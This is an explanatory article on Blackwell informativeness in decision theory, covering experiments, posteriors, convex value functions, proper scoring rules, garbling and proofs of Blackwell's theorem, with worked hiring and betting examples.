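# Blackwell informativeness: when one disclosure is best for every decision maker

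## What are experiments, posteriors and decision problems?

Blackwell informativeness is a way of comparing sources of information about an unknown fact. One source is more informative than another if everyone who maximises expected utility does at least as well with it, whatever choice they face and whatever is at stake. It is named after the American mathematician and statistician David Blackwell (1919–2010). Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman and studied it alongside a second comparison based on added noise. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved that the two comparisons agree even for sources with infinitely many possible outcomes. Statisticians use the comparison to choose between sampling procedures, information theorists to rank noisy channels, and economists to ask what an informed party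 should disclose.

*Private Private Information* (He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz, 2021) gives an example of disclosure in which an employer wants to know whether a job applicant is qualified, and a recommender knows both this and the applicant's age. The recommender wants to tell the employer as much as possible about the qualification and nothing about the age. Simply reporting the qualification works if the two are statistically independent. If they are correlated, that report also reveals something about the age, so the recommender has to withhold some information about the qualification. What to withhold might well depend on how the employer will use the information, which the recommender may not know.

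Blackwell informativeness is different from two other ideas that carry Blackwell's name. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Blackwell optimal policy" in dynamic programming as one that stays optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) treats the approachability theorem separately, as a result about steering average payoffs in a repeated game.

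### States, priors and experiments

The *state* is the unknown fact that a decision maker cares about. For the employer, the state is 1 if the applicant is qualified and 0 if not. The *prior* is the probability that the decision maker assigns to each state before learning anything. With two states, the probability of state 1 determines the whole prior.

An *experiment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible signal in each state. With finitely many states and signals, it is a matrix with one row for each state and one column for each signal, where no entry is negative and every row adds up to 1. Exams, credit scores and letters of reference are all experiments. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the experiment is a prosecutor's investigation, and choosing it means deciding whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run. An experiment is also called a "signal",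 "information structure" or "channel". The matrix does not contain the prior, so the same matrix can describe an exam given to two applicant pools with very different shares of qualified people.

A *disclosure* is an experiment that an informed party chooses for someone else to observe. The term carries Kamenica and Gentzkow's assumptions that the informed party chooses the experiment in advance, that the recipient knows which experiment was chosen, and that nobody can distort or suppress the resulting signal. Without that commitment, the recipient would have to guess at the motives behind each message, which is a different and harder problem.

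Two small experiments will do much of the work. Both concern two equally likely states. The first is the *noisy test*, which gives the right answer with probability 3/4:

| | "high" | "low" |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| State 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The second is the *reveal-or-silence experiment*. With probability r it reveals the state, and otherwise it produces an empty message:

| | "it is 1" | "it is 0" | silence |
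|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | r | 0 | 1 − r |
| State 0 | 0 | r | 1 − r |

Both experiments are well known in information theory. In the terminology of *Exact reconstruction thresholds on hypertrees over a symmetric binary alphabet* (Gu, 2026), the noisy test is a binary symmetric channel with error probability 1/4, so it always gives an answer, but the recipient can never be sure of it. The reveal-or-silence experiment is a binary erasure channel, which loses its input with probability 1 − r and otherwise reports it correctly.

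### From signals to posteriors

The *posterior* is the probability that the decision maker gives to each state after seeing the signal. Bayes' rule supplies it:

posterior of state i after signal s = (prior of i × probability of s in state i) / (total probability of s)

The total probability of s is the sum, over all states, of each state's prior times the probability of s in that state.

In the noisy test, the signal "high" has total probability 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. The probability that the state is 1 and the signal is "high" is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, so the posterior probability of state 1 after "high" is 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 3/4. The signal "low" also has total probability 1/2, but the probability that it occurs together with state 1 is 1/8, so the posterior after "low" is 1/4. Before the signal arrives, the decision maker therefore expects a posterior of 1/4 or 3/4, each with probability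 1/2.

In the reveal-or-silence experiment, the message "it is 1" has probability r/2 and can come only from state 1, so it leads to a posterior of 1. Likewise, "it is 0" has probability r/2 and leads to a posterior of 0. Silence has probability 1/2 × (1 − r) + 1/2 × (1 − r) = 1 − r, half of which comes from state 1, so the posterior stays at 1/2.

Silence leaves beliefs unchanged only because it is equally likely in both states. If a recommender instead revealed good news half of the time and never revealed bad news, silence would have probability 1/2 in state 1 and probability 1 in state 0. An employer who observed silence would then lower the probability of state 1 from 1/2 to 1/3. The meaning of a message therefore depends on the whole rule that produced it, including what that rule would have produced in the other state.

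In both examples the posteriors average to the prior. For the noisy test, 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 1/2. For the reveal-or-silence experiment, r/2 × 0 + (1 − r) × 1/2 + r/2 × 1 = 1/2 for every r. The same holds for every experiment and every prior. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of state i after signal s, multiplied by the total probability of s, equals the prior of i times the probability of s in state i. Summing over all signals gives the prior of i, because the probabilities in row i sum to 1.

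So a decision maker cannot expect an experiment to raise or lower her belief on average. If she did, she should already have changed it. But an experiment can still change how often she takes a particular action. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's leading example, a judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always produces an incriminating result if the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. An incriminating result has total probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 and raises the judge's belief to exactly 0.5; any other result lowers it to 0. The average belief is still 0.3, but the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, even though he knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

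Kamenica and Gentzkow call a distribution of posteriors "Bayes plausible" if its mean is the prior, and they show that Bayesian reasoning imposes no other restriction. For any finite list of posteriors whose probability-weighted average is the prior, some experiment produces it. That experiment has one signal for each posterior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the signal in state i is the posterior probability of i, times the probability of that posterior, divided by the prior probability of i. For example, suppose the prior is 1/2 and the posterior probability of state 1 is either 1/4 or 3/4, with probability 1/2 each. The signal "high", which leads to the posterior 3/4, then has probability 3/4 × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 3/4 in state 1, as in the noisy test. Choosing an experiment therefore amounts to choosing a distribution of posteriors whose mean is the prior.

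### Decision problems

A *decision problem* is a set of actions, with a payoff for each action in each state. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes every action simply as a list of numbers, one per state, since nothing else about it affects the choice. (The older statistical literature counts losses where economists count payoffs; only the sign changes.)

Suppose the employer can hire or reject. Rejecting gives a payoff of 0. Hiring gives 1 − t if the applicant is qualified and −t if not, where t lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the loss from a bad hire relative to the gain from a good one. If q is the probability that the applicant is qualified, the expected payoff from hiring is q(1 − t) − (1 − q)t = q − t, so the employer should hire when q exceeds t. This is a *threshold problem* with cut-off t, and the employer's best expected payoff at belief q is max(q − t, 0).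 The function that gives the best expected payoff at each posterior is called the *value function* of the decision problem, and it is always convex.

An experiment's value in a given decision problem is the average of the value function across posteriors, weighted by the probability of each posterior. For an employer with t = 0.6, the noisy test is worth 1/2 × (0.75 − 0.6) + 1/2 × 0 = 0.075. With no information, the employer would reject everyone and get 0.

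This calculation depends only on the posteriors and their probabilities, not on the number or names of the signals. If a machine prints the result of the noisy test in red or blue at random, there are four signals instead of two, but "high in red" and "high in blue" both lead to 3/4, so no decision maker gains or loses anything from the colour. Blackwell stated this precisely in 1951. Replacing any experiment with a "standard experiment", whose outcome is the posterior that the original signal would have produced under equal priors, leaves the losses that a statistician can achieve unchanged in every decision problem.

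The observation covers a single decision maker who cares only about the state, and it does not extend to privacy. Suppose that age has no bearing on qualification or the test result, and that the machine prints results in red for applicants over fifty and in blue for the rest. The employer's beliefs about qualification have the same distribution as before, so the hiring decision is worth the same, but the employer now also knows who is over fifty.

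### Adding noise

A *garbling* of an experiment is the result of passing its signal through noise that does not depend on the state. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example in which an exam has three grades. Qualified applicants get the top, middle and bottom grade with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and unqualified applicants with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. A clerk tells the employer only "high" or "low", reporting a top grade as "high" and a bottom grade as "low", and tossing a fair coin for a middle one. A qualified applicant is then reported as "high" with probability 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75 and an unqualified one with probability 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25, so the employer is looking at the noisy test.

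The clerk does all this without knowing whether the applicant is qualified, which is what makes the result a garbling of the exam. If P is the matrix for the original experiment and M is the matrix of probabilities with which the clerk converts each grade into each message, the garbled experiment is the product PM. M has one row for each grade, so its probabilities depend on the grade but not on whether the applicant is qualified. If the clerk favoured qualified applicants when using the coin, he would be adding information of his own, and the result would not be a garbling.

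Garbling pulls posteriors together because each new posterior is a weighted average of the old ones. With equal priors, the three grades lead to posteriors of 6/7, 1/2 and 1/7. Of the applicants labelled "high", 70 per cent had the top grade and 30 per cent the middle one, so the posterior after "high" is 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 × 1/2 = 3/4. A second clerk cannot undo the first clerk's garbling, because no average of the garbled posteriors, 1/4 and 3/4, can reach 6/7.

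Anyone who has the original signal can repeat the clerk's procedure, including the coin toss, and act on the garbled message. So a garbling is never worth more than the original experiment in any decision problem. The converse is Blackwell's theorem: if one experiment is never worth more than another in any decision problem, the first must be a garbling of the second.

### Why should one disclosure suit everyone?

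People with different aims usually want different information. In a second example from QuantEcon, exam A passes every qualified applicant and half of the unqualified ones, while exam B passes half of the qualified applicants and none of the unqualified ones. With equal priors, the posterior probability that an applicant is qualified is 2/3 after a pass in exam A and 0 after a fail. For exam B, it is 1 after a pass and 1/3 after a fail.

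| | Gain from exam A | Gain from exam B |
|---|---|---|
| Employer with t = 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Employer with t = 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The employer with the low cut-off hires by default, so information helps only if it is bad enough to stop a hire. Exam B never is, because even those who fail it are qualified with probability 1/3, well above the cut-off of 0.2. The employer with the high cut-off rejects by default, so information helps only if it is good enough to justify a hire, and a pass in exam B is much stronger grounds for hiring than a pass in exam A. Neither employer is mistaken, although they prefer different exams. The mutual information between signal and state, the standard measure of the quantity of information, cannot settle which exam is better because it is the same for both.

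One experiment *Blackwell dominates* another if it is at least as good for every decision problem. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) calls two experiments equivalent if each dominates the other, and calls the dominance strict if it runs only one way. QuantEcon notes that the ranking is the same for every prior that gives each state some probability. Neither exam A nor exam B dominates the other, so the ranking leaves some pairs unordered.

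A permitted disclosure is *undominated* if no other permitted disclosure is strictly more informative. There may be many undominated disclosures, with different ones suiting different decision makers. A permitted disclosure is *greatest* if it is at least as informative as every other permitted disclosure. A greatest disclosure may not exist, but if it does, it is unique up to equivalence.

When the recommender may disclose anything, full disclosure is trivially the greatest disclosure, because every other experiment is a garbling of it. When a rule forbids full disclosure, every permitted disclosure withholds some information, and the two exams suggest that employers will disagree about what to withhold. If a greatest disclosure still exists, no employer would prefer another permitted disclosure. A single agency could then assess applicants for all prospective employers without knowing what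 any of them wanted, as He and colleagues point out.

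## Why is the value of information convex in the posterior?

An experiment is worth the average of the value function over its posteriors, so the shape of that function determines whether spreading the posteriors out helps. The value function is convex because each action's expected payoff is linear in the belief, and the value function is the maximum of these payoffs.

### The upper edge of a set of lines

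With two states, let q be the probability of state 1. An action that pays a in state 1 and b in state 0 has an expected payoff of qa + (1 − q)b. Plotted against q, this is a straight line from b at q = 0 to a at q = 1. The value function U(q) is the highest expected payoff among the available actions.

De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, give an example that amounts to a choice between two bets and a safe option. Betting on state 0 pays 3 in state 0 and nothing in state 1. Betting on state 1 pays 5/2 in state 1 and nothing in state 0. Playing safe pays 2 in both. The value function is therefore

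U(q) = max(3(1 − q), 2, 5q/2).

On a graph with q on the horizontal axis and the payoff on the vertical axis, the line for the bet on state 0 falls from 3 to 0, the line for the safe option is flat at 2, and the line for the bet on state 1 rises from 0 to 5/2. The upper edge of the three lines follows the falling line until q = 1/3, the flat line until q = 4/5, and then the rising line. It looks like a shallow bowl with a corner at each belief where the best action changes.

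A function is convex if its value at a weighted average of two beliefs is never above the same weighted average of its values at those beliefs. U, the highest expected payoff available at each belief, has this property. Each action's expected payoff is linear in the belief, so the expected payoff of the best action at the averaged belief is the weighted average of that action's expected payoffs at the two original beliefs. Neither of those can exceed U at the same belief, so U at the averaged belief is at most the weighted average of U at the original beliefs. The same proof works with three states, where the beliefs fill a triangle and each action's expected payoff is a plane over it.

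### Why free information never hurts

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Since U is convex and the posteriors average to the prior, the average of U over the posteriors is at least U(prior). An agent who maximises expected utility therefore never expects to lose by looking at a free signal.

Information cannot make a decision maker worse off, because she can always ignore the signal and take the action that was best at the prior. The proof of the inequality uses the line that gives her expected payoff from that action at each belief. This line touches U at the prior and lies on or below U everywhere else. Because it is straight, its average height over the posteriors equals its height at the prior, U(prior), so the average of U is at least U(prior).

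The British statistician I. J. Good published a version of this argument in 1967 that does not mention convex functions. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Good was answering a puzzle raised by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A racehorse may have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Each is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should use the second. Good answered that using more evidence gives an expected payoff at least as high as using less.

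His proof splits each action's expected payoff into the parts earned after each signal. For the noisy test in De Lara and Gossner's problem, with equal priors, the parts are as follows.

| | After "high" | After "low" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 0 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Play safe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bet on state 1 | 0.9375 | 0.3125 | 1.25 |

Without the test, the agent must choose a single row, and the best total is 2. With the test, she can choose the best entry in each column, which gives 1 + 1.125 = 2.125. The sum of the column maxima is always at least the largest row total, because she can choose the same row in every column. The test is worth 0.125, all of which comes from switching to the bet on state 0 after "low".

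Others proved results of this kind before Good. Torsell lists an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. Schwarz writes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the conclusion is "clearly false" without its assumptions. The signal must cost nothing, the agent must update by Bayes' rule, and looking must not change the state, the payoffs or anyone else's behaviour.

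### Four decision problems

Suppose the agent guesses the state and gets 1 if she is correct and 0 if she is wrong. Then U(q) = max(q, 1 − q), which is V-shaped with its minimum at q = 1/2. She is right half of the time without information and three quarters of the time with the noisy test, so the test is worth 1/4. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, also considers a second, independent run of the same test. Two "high" results lead to a posterior of 9/10, two "low" results to 1/10, and conflicting results to 1/2, with probabilities 5/16, 5/16 and 3/8. The average of U is then 5/8 × 0.9 + 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.75, the same as with one test.

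The second run adds nothing because it never gives the agent a reason to change her guess. After one "high" she guesses state 1, and a "low" on the second run only brings her back to 1/2, where guessing state 1 is still as good as guessing state 0. De Lara and Gossner correctly say that information has no value exactly when some action that is best at the prior remains best at every posterior. Torsell slightly overstates when information helps by saying that the gain is positive unless the set of best actions is the same after every signal. In this example the set changes, because both guesses are best at 1/2, but the gain is still zero.

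In the threshold problem, the value function max(q − t, 0) is flat up to the cut-off t and then rises, with a single corner. The noisy test is worth the most, 0.125, when t = 1/2, where the employer is undecided before the test. If t is below 1/4 or above 3/4, neither result can change the decision, so the test is worth nothing. Every two-state problem is a mixture of problems like this one, up to a linear term.

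**The quadratic score.** The agent reports a probability p for state 1 and pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the state is 1 and p² if it is 0. Meteorologists call this the Brier score. At belief q the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero if she reports p = q. Her value function is then −q(1 − q), which is smooth and convex. The noisy test reduces the expected penalty from 1/4 to 3/16, so it is worth 1/16.

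**The logarithmic score.** The agent again reports p, but now she receives ln p if the state is 1 and ln(1 − p) if it is 0. Differentiating q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) with respect to p shows that the best report is again p = q. Her value function is

U(q) = q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q),

which is minus the Shannon entropy of her belief, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. The value of an experiment to her is therefore the expected fall in entropy, which is the mutual information between the signal and the state. For the noisy test it is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, or about 0.19 bits.

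Mutual information is therefore the value of information in one particular decision problem. An agent with a different problem has no reason to rank experiments by mutual information. The next table compares the noisy test with an experiment that reveals the state one time in five and otherwise reveals nothing.

| Decision problem | Gain from the noisy test | Gain from reveal-or-silence, r = 1/5 |
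|---|---|---|
| Guessing the state | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| Threshold, t = 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.040 |
| Quadratic score | 0.0625 | 0.050 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.131 | 0.139 |

Only the agent with the logarithmic score prefers the reveal-or-silence experiment. Her value function becomes infinitely steep near 0 and 1, so she places a high value on occasionally being certain. The same disagreement arises when people compare forecasters. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note that different scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. They consider this unavoidable and recommend choosing the score to fit the application.

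The shape of U at the prior also determines how much a little information is worth. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and a test is right with probability 0.51. The test is worth 0.01 to the guesser, who starts at the corner of the V, and 0.0001 to the agent with the quadratic score, whose value function is smooth there. It is worth nothing to the employer with t = 0.6, whose value function is flat around the prior. De Lara and Gossner prove general bounds for all three cases. At a corner, the value of information grows in proportion to the distance beliefs move, and where the value function is smooth and curved, it grows with the square of that distance.

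### Every convex function comes from a decision problem

Conversely, every continuous convex function U on the beliefs is the value function of some decision problem. Liang proves this by building the problem out of tangent lines. Each belief r has one action, defined by a line that touches U at r and lies on or below U elsewhere. The action's payoff is the line's height at q = 0 if the state is 0, and its height at q = 1 if the state is 1. At belief r, this action has an expected payoff of exactly U(r), and no other action does better because every other line is also on or below U. The value function is therefore U.

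For example, if U(q) = q² − q, the tangent at r is the line (2r − 1)q − r², which has height −r² at q = 0 and −(1 − r)² at q = 1. These are the quadratic penalties for reporting r, so the construction recovers the quadratic score from its value function.

The construction works in the same way for scoring rules in general. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the reported probabilities and the state that occurs. It is *proper* if an honest report always has the highest expected payoff, and *strictly proper* if every other report does worse. The tangent-line construction is known as the Savage representation, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it as perhaps the best way to think about proper scoring rules. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the result for finitely many outcomes to McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971), and the general version to Gneiting and Raftery (2007).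 Apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it consists of tangents to a convex function, and strictly proper exactly when that function is strictly convex. (Waghmare and Ziegel count penalties, so their functions are concave.)

We can turn any decision problem into a proper scoring rule by asking the agent for her belief, taking the action that is best for that belief, and giving her the resulting payoff. Truthful reporting maximizes her expected payoff, though other reports may do equally well. In the guessing problem, for example, reports of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same guess and so to the same payoff.

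The tangent to the logarithmic value function becomes vertical as r approaches 0, and a forecaster who reports 0 receives minus infinity if state 1 occurs. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) develops a theory of linear functions that can take infinite values, partly to handle such scores. Allowing only reports strictly between 0 and 1 also avoids infinite payoffs. An agent who is certain of state 0 can then get arbitrarily close to a payoff of 0 without reaching it, so U is a supremum of linear functions but no longer a maximum.

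A decision problem with finitely many actions can have a value function as close as we like to any continuous convex function. For example, if the agent with the quadratic score may report only 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1, her best report is always within 0.05 of her true belief. She therefore loses at most 0.05² = 0.0025 in expected score, and her value function is a chain of straight segments that never falls more than 0.0025 below the original curve.

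Comparing experiments by all decision problems is therefore the same as comparing them by all continuous convex functions of the posterior. If one experiment gives every such function at least as high an average as another does, it is at least as good in every problem with finitely many actions, because the value functions of those problems are continuous and convex. Conversely, if it is at least as good in all those problems, it gives every continuous convex function at least as high an average, because any such function can be approximated arbitrarily closely by their value functions. This is why He and colleagues can define Blackwell dominance by convex functions of the posterior without mentioning actions or payoffs.

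We can also state the comparison in terms of uncertainty. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of uncertainty valid if it is the expected loss from not knowing the state in some decision problem. That loss is min(q, 1 − q) for the guesser, q(1 − q) for the quadratic score, and entropy for the logarithmic score. As Liang presents their result, a measure is valid exactly when it is concave and equals zero whenever the agent is certain. A Blackwell-dominant experiment therefore reduces expected uncertainty at least as much as the experiment it dominates, by every valid measure.

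### Risk aversion and the freedom to choose

The value function is convex in beliefs even for an agent who is risk-averse about money, because the payoffs in a decision problem are utilities that already include her attitude to risk. Her expected utility therefore doesn't fall when an experiment replaces a known belief with a random one. Suppose she can take a sure $36 or guess the state and win $100 if she is right. If her utility is the square root of the money she receives, her value function is max(10q, 10(1 − q), 6). This is convex, like the value function of a risk-neutral agent, max(100q, 100(1 − q), 36). With equal priors and no information, the risk-averse agent takes the sure $36. After either result of the noisy test she prefers to guess, and her expected utility rises from 6 to 7.5.

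The value of information is convex in the posterior because the agent can choose an action after seeing the signal. If she must commit beforehand, her expected payoff is linear in the posterior, so information is worth nothing. In De Lara and Gossner's problem, someone committed to betting on state 0 expects 2.25 after "low" and 0.75 after "high", which average to the 1.5 she expected before the test.

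However, adding an action can make information less valuable. Without the safe option in that problem, the noisy test would raise the expected payoff from 1.5 to 2.0625, a gain of 0.5625. With the safe option, the gain is only 0.125, because the agent already does well without the test. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that a change to a decision problem makes information more valuable exactly when it makes the value function more convex, and gives a geometric condition for when an additional action does so. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies the case where the agent also faces a separate decision about the same state, and its payoffs are added to the existing ones. This always makes the value function more convex, because the new value function is the sum of the two separate ones. The gain from any experiment is likewise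 the sum of its gains in the two problems.

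## Why does ranking by all decision makers coincide with adding noise?

A garbling is never worth more than the original experiment. Blackwell's theorem establishes the converse, that if every decision maker does at least as well with experiment P as with experiment Q, then a single way of adding noise to P reproduces Q for all of them. This direction is less obvious because each decision maker might use P in her own way.

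### Four equivalent conditions

Let P and Q be experiments about the same finite set of states, each with finitely many signals. The following conditions are equivalent:

1. Q is a garbling of P, so that Q = PM for some matrix M of noise probabilities.
2. In every decision problem, the best expected payoff with P is at least as high as with Q.
3. Every continuous convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under P as under Q.
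4. For every finite set of actions, an agent with P can achieve any state-by-state action probabilities that she could achieve with Q.

Condition 4 is about what the agent is able to do, whatever her payoffs. An employer who hires after "high" in the noisy test hires qualified applicants with probability 3/4 and unqualified ones with probability 1/4. With no information she would have to hire both groups at the same rate, and with full disclosure she could choose any two rates she liked. As Demuynck (2026), in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem*, points out, the agent has no interest in the signals beyond these action probabilities. Her expected payoff is the sum, over all states and actions, of

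prior of the state × probability of the action in that state × payoff.

Conditions 2 and 3 are equivalent because value functions are convex and can approximate every continuous convex function. We still need to show that condition 1 implies 3, 2 implies 4, and 4 implies 1.

### From noise to lower payoffs

Take the reveal-or-silence experiment with r = 1/2 and equal priors. A clerk reads the message and passes on only "high" or "low", using these probabilities:

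| | "high" | "low" |
|---|---|---|
| "it is 1" | 1 | 0 |
| "it is 0" | 0 | 1 |
| silence | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The clerk replaces silence with the toss of a fair coin. In state 1 he reports "high" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and in state 0 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The result is the noisy test. The probability of state 1 and a revealing message is 1/4, and the probability of state 1, silence and a coin that lands on "high" is 1/8. The total probability of "high" is 1/2, so the posterior probability of state 1 after "high" is (1/4 + 1/8)/(1/2) = 3/4.

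As with every garbling, this is an average of the original posteriors: half of the "high" reports come from "it is 1", with a posterior of 1, and half from silence, with a posterior of 1/2. Given the original signal, the clerk's report carries no further information about the state, because his noise does not depend on it. Someone who sees only the report therefore averages over the posteriors that the original signal might have produced. Börgers writes out the weights. If the clerk turns signal j into report k with probability M(j, k), the weight on j after report k is

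w(k, j) = (total probability of j × M(j, k)) / (total probability of k).

This is the probability that the original signal was j, given that the report is k.

Condition 3 now follows from Jensen's inequality. For a convex function U, the value of U at the posterior after report k is at most the average of U over the original posteriors, with weights w(k, j). Averaging over all the reports turns the first quantity into the mean of U under the garbled experiment. It turns the second into the mean of U under the original experiment, because the clerk always turns signal j into some report, so the total weight on j is its original probability. The mean of U is therefore at least as high under the original experiment.

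How much a decision maker loses from the noise depends on her problem. The clerk's coin halves the value of the experiment for the agent with the quadratic score, from 1/8 to 1/16. The agent who guesses the state loses nothing, because after silence she could do no better than toss a coin herself.

The averaging formula also works in reverse. We can recover the reveal-or-silence experiment from the noisy test by splitting each posterior into others that average to it. Here 3/4 becomes 1 or 1/2 with equal probability, and 1/4 becomes 0 or 1/2. Blackwell proved in 1951 that Q is a garbling of P exactly when such a splitting turns the posteriors of Q into those of P. Given the splitting's weights w(k, j), Bayes' rule determines the clerk's noise, because M(j, k) equals w(k, j) times the total probability of k, divided by the total probability of j. For silence and "high" this gives (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2)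 = 1/2, which matches the clerk's fair coin.

### From payoffs back to noise

The hard part is to show that if Q is not a garbling of P, some decision maker is better off with Q than with P. The proof does this by finding that decision maker's payoffs.

Consider an employer who can hire or reject. Let x be the probability that she hires a qualified applicant and y the probability that she hires an unqualified one. Suppose she has the reveal-or-silence experiment, and hires with probability a after "it is 1", b after "it is 0" and c after silence. Then

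x = ra + (1 − r)c and y = rb + (1 − r)c,

so x − y = r(a − b), which lies between −r and r. She can in fact achieve every pair of hiring rates that differ by at most r. On a graph of x against y, these pairs form a band around the diagonal of the unit square. The noisy test allows rates of 3/4 and 1/4, a difference of 1/2. That pair lies on the edge of the band if r = 1/2 and outside it if r = 1/5.

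When r = 1/5, the line x − y = 0.3 separates the band from the noisy test's point. Its coefficients, +1 on x and −1 on y, correspond to payoffs of 1 for a qualified hire, −1 for an unqualified hire, and 0 for a rejection. With equal priors, the employer's expected payoff is (x − y)/2. She gets 1/4 with the noisy test and at most 1/10 with the reveal-or-silence experiment, so the noisy test cannot be a garbling of the reveal-or-silence experiment.

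The general proof works the same way. Demuynck's version, based on de Oliveira's *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (2018), has four steps.

The agent chooses from a finite set of actions. A strategy is a matrix D that gives the probability of each action after each signal of P, so the table PD gives the probability of each action in each state. Multiplying each row of PD by the prior probability of its state would give the joint distribution of state and action. The *achievable set* contains every table PD that the agent can produce by choosing a strategy. It is bounded because the entries of each table are probabilities. It is closed because the set of strategies is closed and bounded and PD varies continuously with D. It is convex because the agent can randomize between two strategies to achieve any weighted average of their tables.

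Suppose condition 4 fails, so some table T achievable with Q lies outside the set of tables achievable with P. That set is closed and convex, so a hyperplane separates it from T. This means there is a number c for each state and action such that the sum of c × (action probability) is strictly higher for T than for every table achievable with P.

Suppose an agent's payoff from each action in each state is the corresponding c divided by the state's prior probability. The prior cancels in the expected payoff, leaving the sum used in the hyperplane separation. The agent therefore gets a higher expected payoff from Q, using the strategy that produces T, than from P with any strategy. This contradicts condition 2, so condition 2 implies condition 4.

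To construct the garbling, let the available actions be the names of Q's signals. An agent with Q can announce the signal she sees, so her table of action probabilities is Q itself. By condition 4, an agent with P has some strategy D that produces the same table, so PD = Q. D is therefore the noise the clerk adds to P's signals, and Q is a garbling of P.

The proof needs only one prior and one set of actions, as long as there are at least as many actions as Q has signals. Perez-Richet (2017) similarly proves the result in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* by fixing the prior and the actions and varying only the agent's utility.

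Restricting the number of actions further can break the equivalence. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, give an example with three states. Experiment P reveals the state half of the time and is otherwise silent. Experiment Q always rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. In every problem with two actions, P is at least as good as Q. But suppose there are three actions, each of which loses 5 in one state and gains 1 in the other two. With Q, the agent can always choose the action that would lose only in the state she has ruled out, so she is certain to gain 1. With P and equal priors, she gains 1 if the state is revealed but loses 1 on average after silence, so her expected payoff is 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh give it as −2, a slip that doesn't affect the comparison.)

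### One garbling for every problem

Börgers, following a 1954 textbook by Blackwell and Girshick, presents a different proof that makes it clearer why a single garbling works for every decision maker. The proof uses a game between a clerk and an opponent. The clerk chooses how to turn each signal of P into one of the signals of Q. The opponent chooses a loss between 0 and 1 for each signal of Q in each state. The clerk pays the opponent the expected loss under his garbled version of P, minus the expected loss under Q, with all states equally likely.

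Suppose that P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem. If the opponent has to announce the losses before the clerk moves, the clerk can turn each signal of P into whichever signal of Q has the lowest expected loss at the posterior following P's signal. He then never pays more than zero. This garbling depends on the losses, which is why condition 2 alone seems weaker than condition 1.

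The payment is linear in each player's choice, so the game has an equilibrium and the order of moves does not matter. The clerk therefore has one garbling that keeps the payment at or below zero whatever losses the opponent chooses. Under that garbling, no signal can be more likely in any state than it is under Q, because the opponent could then make the payment positive by attaching a loss only to that signal in that state. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1 under both experiments, they must all be equal, so the garbling reproduces Q exactly.

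When Q is a garbling of P, adding noise to P's signal reproduces the probabilities of Q, but not the particular result that someone else got from running Q. Two independent runs of the noisy test are garblings of each other, because they have the same matrix, but a person who has seen one result cannot work out the other. Börgers therefore treats redundancy as a separate idea, in which P makes Q redundant if having both is no better than having P alone. The second run of the noisy test is not redundant, since one run is worth 0.0625 to the agent with the quadratic score and two are worth 0.1. But if the clerk produces his report from the signal of P, the report is redundant for anyone who has already seen that signal.

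### Why the prior does not matter

The ranking is the same for every prior that gives each state some probability, because the prior and the payoffs enter an agent's expected payoff only as a product. Bertschinger and Rauh use this in a short proof. Let p be a prior with no zeros and let q be any other prior. Multiplying every payoff in state i by q(i)/p(i) gives an agent with prior p the same best strategies and expected payoffs as an agent with prior q and the original payoffs. Suppose P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem under p. Those problems include the ones with rescaled payoffs, so P is also at least as good as Q in every decision problem under q.

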